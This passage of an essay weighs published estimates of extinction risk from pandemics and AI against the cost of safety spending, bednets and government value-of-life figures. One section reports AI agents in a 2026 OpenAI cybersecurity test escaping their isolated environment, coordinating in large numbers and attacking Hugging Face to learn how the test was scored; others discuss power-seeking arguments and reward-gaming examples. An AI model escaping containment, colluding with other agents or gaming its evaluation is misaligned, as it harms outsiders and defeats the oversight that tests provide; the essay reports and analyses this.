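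People can measure much of what preparedness achieves against familiar diseases. A trial can show how many fewer vaccinated people fall ill, and a health ministry can count how many days earlier a new monitoring system caught an outbreak. But you need an assumption to get from those results to the chance that humanity survives a virus designed to be unstoppable. The success of an influenza vaccine doesn't show how quickly anyone could make a vaccine for a new disease. The 1% is therefore mostly a judgement, even though the costs behind it come from real budgets.

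The following table keeps the 1% and changes the baseline. It also assumes, as before, that a smaller sum achieves its proportional share.

| Risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century | $250 billion | $1 billion | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600,000 (lowest model) | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 1.5 quadrillion |
| 1 in 22,000 (geometric mean) | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 550 million | 1 in 55 trillion |
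| 1 in 50 (highest model) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 125 billion |
| 1 in 30 (Ord's judgement) | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 75 billion |

Using the geometric mean, a single donor's $10,000 gift has a one-in-55-trillion chance of preventing extinction, which is only 18 times better than the odds Pascal gave for the pint. Because the pint costs £2, its odds per pound are about 200 times better than those of the healthcare spending.

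Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose low figures on purpose, while Pascal had no reason to stop at one in a quadrillion rather than go a million times lower. This weakens the case for concluding that pandemic preparedness is a worse bet than a stranger's story about an electricity bill. Tarsney's two estimates for biosecurity spending, scaled up to $10,000, are one in 2.5 trillion and one in a billion. The higher estimate is more than 50,000 times the figure derived from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper, and no measurement shows which estimate is right.

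On published estimates, a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness is several thousand times less likely to prevent extinction than a dollar spent on AI safety. People often consider pandemic preparedness the safer bet because everyone has seen a pandemic. Past pandemics are a good reason to expect more of them, but a much weaker reason to trust an estimate of the chance that one causes extinction.

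### Asking the researchers

The baseline risks from engineered viruses and from AI overlap, because AI could help people design such viruses. The rest of the risk from AI has no record of past disasters to extrapolate from, and most estimates of it come from asking people.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation ran a large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the latest results only in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes them. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

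In the best-known survey question, researchers estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording from the 2023 survey, in which the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In the 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The question sets no time limit, and it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. An answer of 10% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that everyone will die this century.

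The political writer Hanania points out how widely the answers vary. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. In an earlier chart from 2022, experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.1% to 100% and were spread fairly evenly over the powers of ten in between. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The quartiles are also round numbers (1%, 10% and 25%), and people who had calculated their answers would probably have produced less round ones.

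With a response rate of 10%, you might suspect that mainly worried researchers replied. There is a limit to how much this could matter. The 1,489 people who answered some version of the question gave a mean of 18.2%. If everybody else on the list thought the risk was exactly zero, the mean for the whole list would still be

(1,489/19,874) × 18.2% ≈ 1.4%,

which is 14 times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume. This is a limit on how far the survey could misrepresent researchers' opinions, though, and the opinions could still be wrong.

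One reason to doubt these estimates is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. Researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. If the researchers' forecasts shift by 56 years between two similar questions, their views about extinction may not be very firm either.

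Estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question from the same survey, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. However, they had chosen to attend, and the organisers had slightly reworded the question.

Several people who have worked on AI give figures in the same range as the survey. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, accepted 10% within a decade as a reasonable estimate but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving,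 formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, says about half. The interviewers say that they approached people through their own contacts and that safety researchers are overrepresented.

These are all judgements. We can trust a weather forecaster's next forecast if it has rained on about 10% of the days for which she forecast a 10% chance, but we can't check these probabilities that way, because humanity will either survive AI or not, and that will happen only once.

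The baseline could be higher than forecasts suggest, because it assumes no further effort to reduce the risk, while forecasts account for everything people are expected to do. A reader of Hanania noted that optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will restrict the technology. Someone who puts the risk at 2% because she expects a huge effort to make AI safe might put it at 20% if she expected none.

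### A forecasting panel

A panel that forecasts specific events is a useful contrast because it is clearer what its members are predicting. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts between May and June 2026 about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years.

The median expert's estimate depended on how fast AI advances before 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant by then, the estimated chance of such a catastrophe is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Forecasters disagreed partly about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion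 of damage, so most of them expect some kind of warning.

Killing a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, is very far from killing everyone. Let *F* be a catastrophe of this size and *Q* the chance that humanity avoids extinction if it happens. The risk of extinction by this route is then

P(*F*) × (1 − *Q*).

If *P*(*F*) is 10%, as in the panel's faster scenario, and the chance of surviving, *Q*, is 99%, the extinction risk is 0.1%. In the slower scenario, *P*(*F*) is 2%, and *Q* would have to be 95% for the risk to reach 0.1%. The panel gave no figure for *Q*. If *Q* is 99.99%, the extinction risk is between one in 500,000 and one in 100,000, which is 100 to 500 times lower than Greaves and MacAskill's figure. This calculation leaves out permanent disempowerment, which could be a catastrophe even if it killed no one.

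### Whether AI systems would seek that much power

Many people who expect an AI catastrophe think AI systems will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usual arguments don't show that AI systems would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe.

He begins with an argument by Joe Carlsmith, which predicts that by 2070

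- it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals;
- there will be strong incentives to build them;
- it will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than ones that merely look attractive enough to use;
- some of those flawed systems will seek power over people;
- they will end up disempowering all of humanity; and
- this will be an existential catastrophe.

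Thorstad accepts that power would help AI systems achieve many goals. But money would help him too, and he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even people who do rob banks rarely want to rule the world. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about people that they would permanently disempower all of us to get what they want.

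Many AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that many of these systems are very simple, and that none of their mistakes comes close to a wish to overthrow humanity. He told GPT-4o, a language model now fairly old, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

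He also examines a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues. Suppose an AI system values being shut down at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. It will let you shut it down. But if you shuffle those values among the outcomes, the 3 usually goes to a different outcome, and the system prefers to stay on. Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that the system prefers keeping its options open in at least as many shuffles as it prefers closing them off.

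Thorstad doubts that this is much evidence about any system that people would actually train. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one. He adds that you could replace the off switch with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. This gives the system more options than staying in the world does, so by the same reasoning most systems would choose to count sheep. Either that is true and the danger is easy to fix, or counting options is a bad way to predict what a system will do.

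Thorstad's objection weakens the case for high estimates, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and he gives no probability of his own. Suppose his paper persuades you to give the power-seeking step only a 1% chance, and you give each of the other five 60%, assuming that the steps before it hold. The whole argument has a probability of 0.01 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.08%. That is far below the survey's median but close to the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume. To get down to one in a billion, you would have to give each of the six steps a probability of about 3%.

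A catastrophe might also happen without any AI system seeking power. Greaves and MacAskill include the possibility that a dictator uses advanced AI to dominate the world and make his rule permanent. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing more and more power to AI as they automate the economy (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

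### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could beat it.

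This is better evidence than a bucket on a tomato-watering robot, because large numbers of capable agents broke through a barrier, worked together and harmed an outsider for the sake of a score. Their behaviour corresponds to robbing the bank in Thorstad's comparison. It also makes GPT-4o's answer about tumours less reassuring, because a system can give the right moral reasons in a conversation and behave differently when it has a task to finish.

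They were trying to get a test result, however, and showed no sign of wanting to rule the world. Nothing in the attack suggests that they could have killed people on a large scale, let alone reached every survivor.

How much the attack should change your estimate depends on how much more likely it was if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Suppose it was three times as likely. An estimate of 0.1% then rises to 0.3%, one of 1% to about 3%, and one of 10% to 25%. These are large changes for a government deciding what to do, but all are smaller than a factor of ten. An attack might also lower the risk if it alarms people into taking precautions they would otherwise have put off.

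### Where the one in 100,000 comes from

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the effect of spending $1 billion takes up only a few sentences of their paper. They note that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI between 1% and 10%, and cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%. They lower this to a baseline of 0.1%, which is therefore their own judgement, based on the judgements of others.

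Their estimate that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk has even less support, because they give no calculation or survey for it. The estimate also covers both technical research and efforts to get countries and companies to cooperate, and they don't say how much of the 1% belongs to each. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute that Gowers advises, accepts that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, at least in the short term.

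The 1% may also be out of date. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation focused on these issues was spending less than $30 million a year on them, so $1 billion would have paid for more than thirty years of its work. They call this neglect crucial to their argument. The field has grown since then, and Thorstad mentions that one organisation, the Future of Life Institute, received over $600 million.

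Suppose, as a simple model, that every doubling of a field's total spending removes 10% of the risk. Adding $1 billion to a field that would otherwise spend $10 billion is about a seventh of a doubling, and removes 1.4% of the risk. Adding it to a field that would otherwise spend $100 billion removes only 0.14%. The 10% is invented, but any model with diminishing returns behaves similarly.

Researchers can measure how often a safety technique fixes a fault in today's AI systems. To estimate how much of the extinction risk it would remove, they also have to judge whether that fault is the one that would cause extinction, whether the technique would still work on a far more capable system, and whether companies would use it. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. His belief is some evidence, since he knows the work well, but it is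 still a judgement. In the 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more AI safety research. That is also a judgement, and it doesn't estimate how much the research would achieve.

| Number | Estimate | How people arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from all natural causes, per century | at most about 1 in 870 | Modelled from the age of our species |
| Extinction-level pandemic this century | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50 | Modelled, with results far apart |
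| Share of that risk removed by $250 billion | 1% | Mostly judged |
| AI catastrophe this century | at least 0.1% | Judged |
| Share of that risk removed by $1 billion | at least 1% | Judged |

### How wrong the numbers would have to be

The chance that $1 billion averts an AI catastrophe would have to be 10 billion times lower to match the one in a quadrillion that Pascal gave the pint. If $1 billion still removed 1% of the risk, the baseline risk would have to be one in 10 trillion, which would make an AI catastrophe this century hundreds of times less likely than extinction by a ten-kilometre asteroid. If the baseline stayed the same, $1 billion would have to remove only a trillionth of the risk. Alternatively, both numbers could be too high by a factor of 100,000.

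| Spending | Chance of averting catastrophe | Powers of ten above the pint |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| $10,000 on AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 5 |
| $250 billion on pandemics | 1 in 2.2 million | nearly 9 |
| $1 billion on pandemics | 1 in 550 million | just over 6 |
| $10,000 on pandemics | 1 in 55 trillion | just over 1 |

It's hard to see how the baseline for AI could be wrong by that much. As with Tarsney's biosecurity figures, even a 1% chance that the median researcher's 10% is right contributes 0.1% to your own estimate. To reach one in 10 trillion, you would have to be almost perfectly certain that the researcher's figure is wrong, and nobody has evidence that good about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Similarly, for pandemics, a 1% chance that Ord's one in 30 is right contributes one in 3,000, seven times the figure Greaves and MacAskill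 use.

A mugger could also ask his victim to accept a 1% chance that he is honest, but the victim would have no reason to do so. There is more reason to take AI researchers' estimates seriously, because the researchers at least know a good deal about AI.

There is less reason to rule out a much lower figure for the share of the risk that money removes, because no survey of informed people has given a lower bound for it. For a $10,000 gift to AI safety to have odds as low as Pascal's in the pub, the full $1 billion would have to remove a ten-millionth of the risk instead of a hundredth. If the work either removes 1% of the risk or does no good at all, you would need to be 99.999% sure that it does no good, and few sceptics would claim that. For pandemic preparedness, a much smaller drop would be enough. If the healthcare programme removed 0.05% of the risk instead of 1%, a $10,000 donor would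 have worse odds than Pascal.

If the work might also cause a catastrophe, the share shrinks even without such certainty. But help and harm would have to match to within about one part in 100,000 for the odds for the gift to AI safety research to fall to those for the pint.

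## Whether the projects are worth funding without counting the distant future

Someone who says we should fund AI safety research may mean only that it is worth what it costs, like a flood barrier or a safer road junction, or that it does more good than anything else the money could buy, including bednets. Greaves and MacAskill defend the second, stronger claim, and critics usually attack it, but a government can fund the research without believing it.

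The charge of mugging is serious only if a project needs an astronomical payoff to justify its funding. If you count only people alive today, a project can save at most 8.2 billion lives, and a fundraiser can't answer your doubts by appealing to the far larger number of people who might someday live across the galaxy.

### What $1 billion buys for people alive today

On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, $1 billion of AI safety spending has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the money saves

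8,200,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 82,000 lives

in expectation, at about $12,000 each.

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that $11.8 million was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. At $12,000 per life saved, AI safety research costs about a thousandth of the department's main figure.

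Spending $1 billion comes to 12 cents for each person alive, and it buys each of them a one-in-100,000 cut in their risk of being killed. At the department's rate, a cut that size is worth $118 to an American. The chance that the money achieves anything is still small, so Buffon, who ignored any probability below one in 10,000, would still object. But he would object only to the low probability, because the payoff is no longer astronomical.

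Bednets are harder to beat. Greaves and MacAskill take their figure of $4,000 a life from GiveWell's 2020 estimates. If the cost is now $5,000, $1 billion of bednets saves 200,000 people, more than twice as many as the AI research. For the research to draw level, its chance of averting a catastrophe would have to be

200,000 / 8,200,000,000 = 1/41,000.

This is only 2.4 times the lower bound. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.25% instead of 0.1%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, AI safety research narrowly beats bednets even when only people alive today are counted.

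This comparison is too favorable to AI safety for three reasons. The estimate covers the coming century, and many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe in, say, 2080. Bednets mostly save young children, who have more years left than the average person. And in some of the catastrophes Greaves and MacAskill have in mind, a dictator or an AI system takes permanent control but leaves many people alive. Together these could easily reduce the benefit by a factor of three or four, which would matter a great deal in the comparison with bednets but hardly at all in a comparison with $11.8 million.

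Gowers was making the weaker claim in October 2026 when he counted over eight million expected lives from a 0.1% cut in risk. He didn't mention bednets, but if the institute spent $100 million, it would need a one-in-410,000 chance of preventing extinction to match them, about 1/400 of the 0.1% he supposed. He didn't claim to be an expert or to be as worried as Tsimerman. He joined the institute's panel because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think about it.

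The same arithmetic changes what Pascal should do in Balfour's pub. He gave the stranger's story a probability of one in a quadrillion, so with 8.2 billion people at stake, buying the pint saves an expected 0.0000082 lives for £2. That is about £240,000 per life, so bednets, at $5,000 per life, would do roughly 60 times as much good. Pascal can therefore give his £2 to the malaria charity instead and still maximise expected value.

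At Pascal's odds, the pint would also be good value by a transport department's standards, since £240,000 a life is far less than $11.8 million. But those odds were only a guess. At odds of one in 10²⁰, the pint would have cost £24 billion a life, and the stranger couldn't have lowered that figure by promising to save more living people, because the promise already covered everyone alive.

### Pandemics that don't threaten the species

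Pandemic preparedness does much worse than AI safety if the only benefit counted is preventing extinction. On the middle estimate of the risk, the $250 billion healthcare programme has a one-in-2.2-million chance of preventing extinction. That saves about 3,700 living people in expectation, at $67 million each, which is more than even the Department of Transportation would spend to save a life. On Ord's estimate of a one-in-30 risk, the cost falls to about $92,000 a life.

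Luckily, the case for preparedness doesn't depend on extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%. Cutting that to 0.8% would be worth

0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year,

and the pandemic measures they recommend would cost less than that. They think these measures could easily reduce the risk by a fifth. That is a judgement, but the frequency of pandemics and the damage they do are matters of record, and people can check whether vaccines and early warnings work before anything threatens the species.

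This argument covers only projects that help in ordinary pandemics. It can justify prototype vaccines and better masks for hospitals, but not a sealed refuge for a few hundred people, which would have done almost nothing to reduce the harm from COVID-19.

### What the American government should pay

Shulman and Thornley apply the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Starting mostly from Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from these causes at at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. On these figures, an American's risk of dying in one during that decade is about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

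They recommend a package of measures for the decade. It includes vaccines and protective equipment, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans works out as follows:

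- With a world population below nine billion, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, so the package cuts each person's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If all the benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

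The package is worth its cost even if foreigners and future generations count for nothing. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to living Americans, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley actually expect a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. At that reduction, with the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

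The weakest number here is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend it, they ask you to imagine a vast collection of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar but have no measurement to support it. If the risk this decade is 1.85%, the package has to remove about a thirtieth of it to break even on their cautious assumptions. If the risk is only 0.1%, the package has to remove more than 60% of it, which is much harder to believe.

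Even so, the mistake would be an ordinary one. To justify $400 billion on those assumptions, the package needs about a one-in-1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A programme this expensive would fail the test if its chance were one in a billion, because the value of saving 330 million lives isn't large enough to make up for such low odds.

The package is also weak evidence about AI work alone, because at most $10 billion of it goes to AI safety and governance and most of the rest goes to pandemics. Counting only Americans, the $1 billion for AI safety would save 3,300 lives in expectation, at about $300,000 each. This easily passes the test if the catastrophe is coming soon. If it is fifty years away, a 7% discount rate reduces the lowest value of a life from $7 million to about $240,000, and the research narrowly fails. At 3%, the value is still $1.6 million and the research passes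 comfortably. The result can therefore depend more on a finance ministry's choice of discount rate than on views about Pascal's mugging.

Whether a project is worth funding also depends on the size of the country paying for it. In a country of five million people, the same $1 billion saves 50 citizens in expectation, at $20 million each, so it would be rational to let others pay. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about a hypothetical $1 trillion project that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would cost too much for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but it could be a good investment for a group of countries that shared the cost.

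### What longtermism adds

Although Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, they advise longtermists against asking governments to go further. If the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government would have reason to raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and train colonies of people to live underground, all for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would vote out a government that did this. Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want.

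They also doubt that the extra sacrifice would achieve much. The measures that reduce extinction risk most cheaply mostly pass the ordinary test already, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. A monitoring network that halved the second probability would remove half a percentage point. Safer laboratories that then halved the first probability would remove another quarter of a point, compared with half a point if they had come first.

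Longtermism still adds a reason to fund projects that do little for people alive today. The main example is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Few taxpayers would get a place in one, so a refuge looks like poor value for money if you count only the lives it saves soon. But some people would pay a little to give humanity a second chance, as some pay to protect wilderness they will never visit. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should count this willingness to pay too. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

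How much people are willing to pay to prevent extinction may depend on how much they have thought about it. In one survey, 23% judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity barely survives. This rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Longtermists can try to persuade their fellow citizens that extinction is uniquely bad, and public funding to prevent it can increase if they succeed.

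### How many future people it takes to beat bednets

Some people leave future generations out on principle. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. Greaves and colleagues describe this as caring about improving people's lives but not about creating more good lives. Extinction is then bad mainly because of the people it kills. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a bad AI outcome could leave a huge population living under a permanent tyranny, and that even most person-affecting views would want to prevent that.

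If you do count future people, whether the projects are worth funding depends on how many you count. The table shows how many lives $1 billion saves in expectation, assuming a one in 100,000 chance of success for AI safety, a one in 550 million chance for pandemic preparedness, and a cost of $5,000 per life saved for bednets. It leaves out the benefits of preventing smaller pandemics and any effects that bednets have on later generations.

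| People at stake | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion alive today | 82,000 | 15 | 200,000 |
| 18 billion, with this century's births | 180,000 | 33 | 200,000 |
| 118 billion, with ten more centuries | 1.2 million | 215 | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 trillion | 1.8 billion | 200,000 |

AI safety becomes a better use of money than bednets once you count 20 billion future people. Greaves and colleagues expect more than ten billion births this century, so it is enough to count your grandchildren's generation and a few after that. The threshold is about 110 trillion people for pandemic preparedness and about 70 quadrillion for the search for the remaining large asteroids.

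Critics are therefore right that some longtermist priorities are worth funding only if the future is enormous. AI safety isn't clearly one of them, unless its chance of success is much lower than Greaves and MacAskill think. The same is true for a single donor with $10,000 to give. With 10¹⁴ future people, $10,000 for AI safety saves an expected 10,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, it saves 0.8 of a life, while the same money spent on bednets saves two. If we also count a few centuries of descendants, AI safety again saves more lives than bednets, though by a far smaller margin.

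### Whether the effects last

The larger rows of the table assume that the benefit of preventing a catastrophe lasts. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* tests what happens if the benefit fades.

He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce existential risk, and he counts only the effects more than a thousand years from now. By then, humanity may have died out anyway, or, if it had already died out, another intelligent species may have taken its place. He calls events that cancel the effect in these ways exogenous nullifying events. If they happen at a rate *r* per year, the chance that the effect survives for *t* years is e⁻ʳᵗ, which shrinks as *t* grows.

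Tarsney then estimates the chance that spending $1 million makes the difference to whether humanity survives the thousand years. He supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for the whole period, they could raise its probability by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of humanity's total. Its share of the one percentage point is therefore 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He thinks this estimate is almost certainly far too low, and chooses it to make the case for longtermism harder to make.

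In his simpler model, called the steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and enjoys six billion healthy years of life every year. Each year that the effect lasts is then worth

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000 = 0.00012 healthy years.

To reach 10,000 at that rate, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average, so *r* has to be below about 0.000000012 a year. That would be hard for a species on one planet to achieve.

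In the other model, people start to settle the stars in a thousand years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the number of inhabited stars, each with 300 million people, grows roughly in proportion. On these assumptions, reducing existential risk beats public health if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds a rate that low plausible but not obvious. If *r* is one in 100,000, nearly all the benefit comes in the first million or two million years, so he suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, not billions.

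But nobody knows which model is right, and someone who maximises expected value has to average across them. Suppose you think space settlement has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening and, if it does, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that *r* is as low as one in a million. The chance of both is one in a million, but that possibility alone makes the existential risk work 47 times as valuable as public health. If you also allow tiny chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of digital minds around each star, the ratio rises above 100 billion.

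Tarsney is uneasy about longtermism beating public health this way. The money has a one-in-50-trillion chance of making any difference, and most of its value then depends on further unlikely assumptions. He says the whole advantage over public health could depend on a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Someone who thinks $1 million has a one-in-10-million chance of making the difference, and that humanity will probably settle space, might put the combined probability at one in 100 million or higher. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives if you accept expected value theory, but that on some reasonable views of the world it depends on minute probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

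Whether yours is one of those views depends mostly on what you think money can do now. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, $1 million has a one-in-100-million chance of averting an AI catastrophe, 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If humanity gets through the rest of the thousand years safely, the effect would then have to last only 167 years to match public health in the steady state model. If humanity has only a one-in-ten chance of getting through them, the effect would have to last about 1,700 years, which is still possible without anyone leaving Earth.

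### If the danger never passes

Many longtermists think the present century is very dangerous. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that such danger may be a reason to expect less from spending on safety, even though it seems like a reason to spend more.

Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, and each century it survives is equally valuable. It can then expect to survive four more centuries, or five if we removed this century's risk. If the risk is instead 1% in every century, it can expect to survive 99 more, or 100 if we removed this century's risk. In both cases, removing this century's risk gains one century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century, however high the risk is.

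Removing a given share of existential risk is worth the same however large the risk is. Removing a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, is worth less if the risk is high, because the people you save are likely to die in the next catastrophe. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk threatens the claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

The argument works well against Bostrom's figure of ten quadrillion lives, but less well against AI safety research. If the risk stays at 20% per century and ten billion people live in each century, averting a catastrophe now saves five centuries' worth of people on average, or 50 billion. A one-in-100,000 chance of doing that is worth 500,000 lives, more than the 200,000 from bednets. The two would be equal only if the risk were 50% in every century. For pandemic preparedness, 50 billion people is far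 too few, so anyone who expects the danger to continue should justify that work by the ordinary pandemics it prevents.

Longtermists can recover the astronomical value if we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk of catastrophe is high now but will soon fall. If the risk is 20% this century and next, and 0.01% in every later century, averting a catastrophe now saves about 8,000 centuries instead of five. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a fall. Tarsney also gives some reasons for doubt. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but perhaps not from hostile AI or engineered diseases, and people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the dangers that worry us most today.

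One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied online that as people become richer and better informed, they will probably spend more on avoiding death, until reducing the risk further would cost more than it was worth. That is a reasonable guess about a well-run civilisation, but Shulman and Thornley complain that the richest country on Earth hasn't done this yet.

A longer reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that the annual risk of extinction may be low even if it never falls. The economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year gives humanity an expected thousand years. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, and a tenth of it gives 10,000 years. If you find the two figures equally believable, the expected future is 5,500 years, whereas the average of the two rates would give only about 1,800. Being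 unsure about the risk therefore lengthens the expected future, because the optimistic estimate adds more years than the pessimistic one takes away.

Even a very small continuing risk of extinction makes humanity unlikely to survive for a billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years, which gives humanity about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. Its expected future would still be 100 million years. If ten billion people lived in each century, that would be 10¹⁶ people, the same number as in Bostrom's original calculation.

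A critic could fairly raise the Pascal's mugging objection again here. If you give a 1% chance to a risk that low and otherwise expect the risk to stay at 20% a century, nearly all of the expected future comes from that 1% chance. A 1% chance isn't absurdly small, but someone else could propose an even safer civilisation and give it a one-in-a-million chance.

### When bednets win

Greaves and MacAskill concede that bednets would win on the pessimistic figures they consider unreasonable, a 0.001% risk of which $1 billion removes only 0.001%. With 10¹⁴ future people, the money then saves

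10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives

in expectation, or 0.001 for every $100, while bednets at $4,000 a life save 0.025, which is 25 times as much.

At $100,000 a life, the research would still be far cheaper than most of what a transport department does. But that price depends entirely on counting 10¹⁴ people. If only the 8.2 billion alive today count, $1 billion saves 0.82 of a life. Adding everyone born in the next eleven centuries lowers the cost to about $85 million a life. The cost would fall below $11.8 million a life only if more than about 850 billion people were at stake, and below $400,000 only if more than 25 trillion were.
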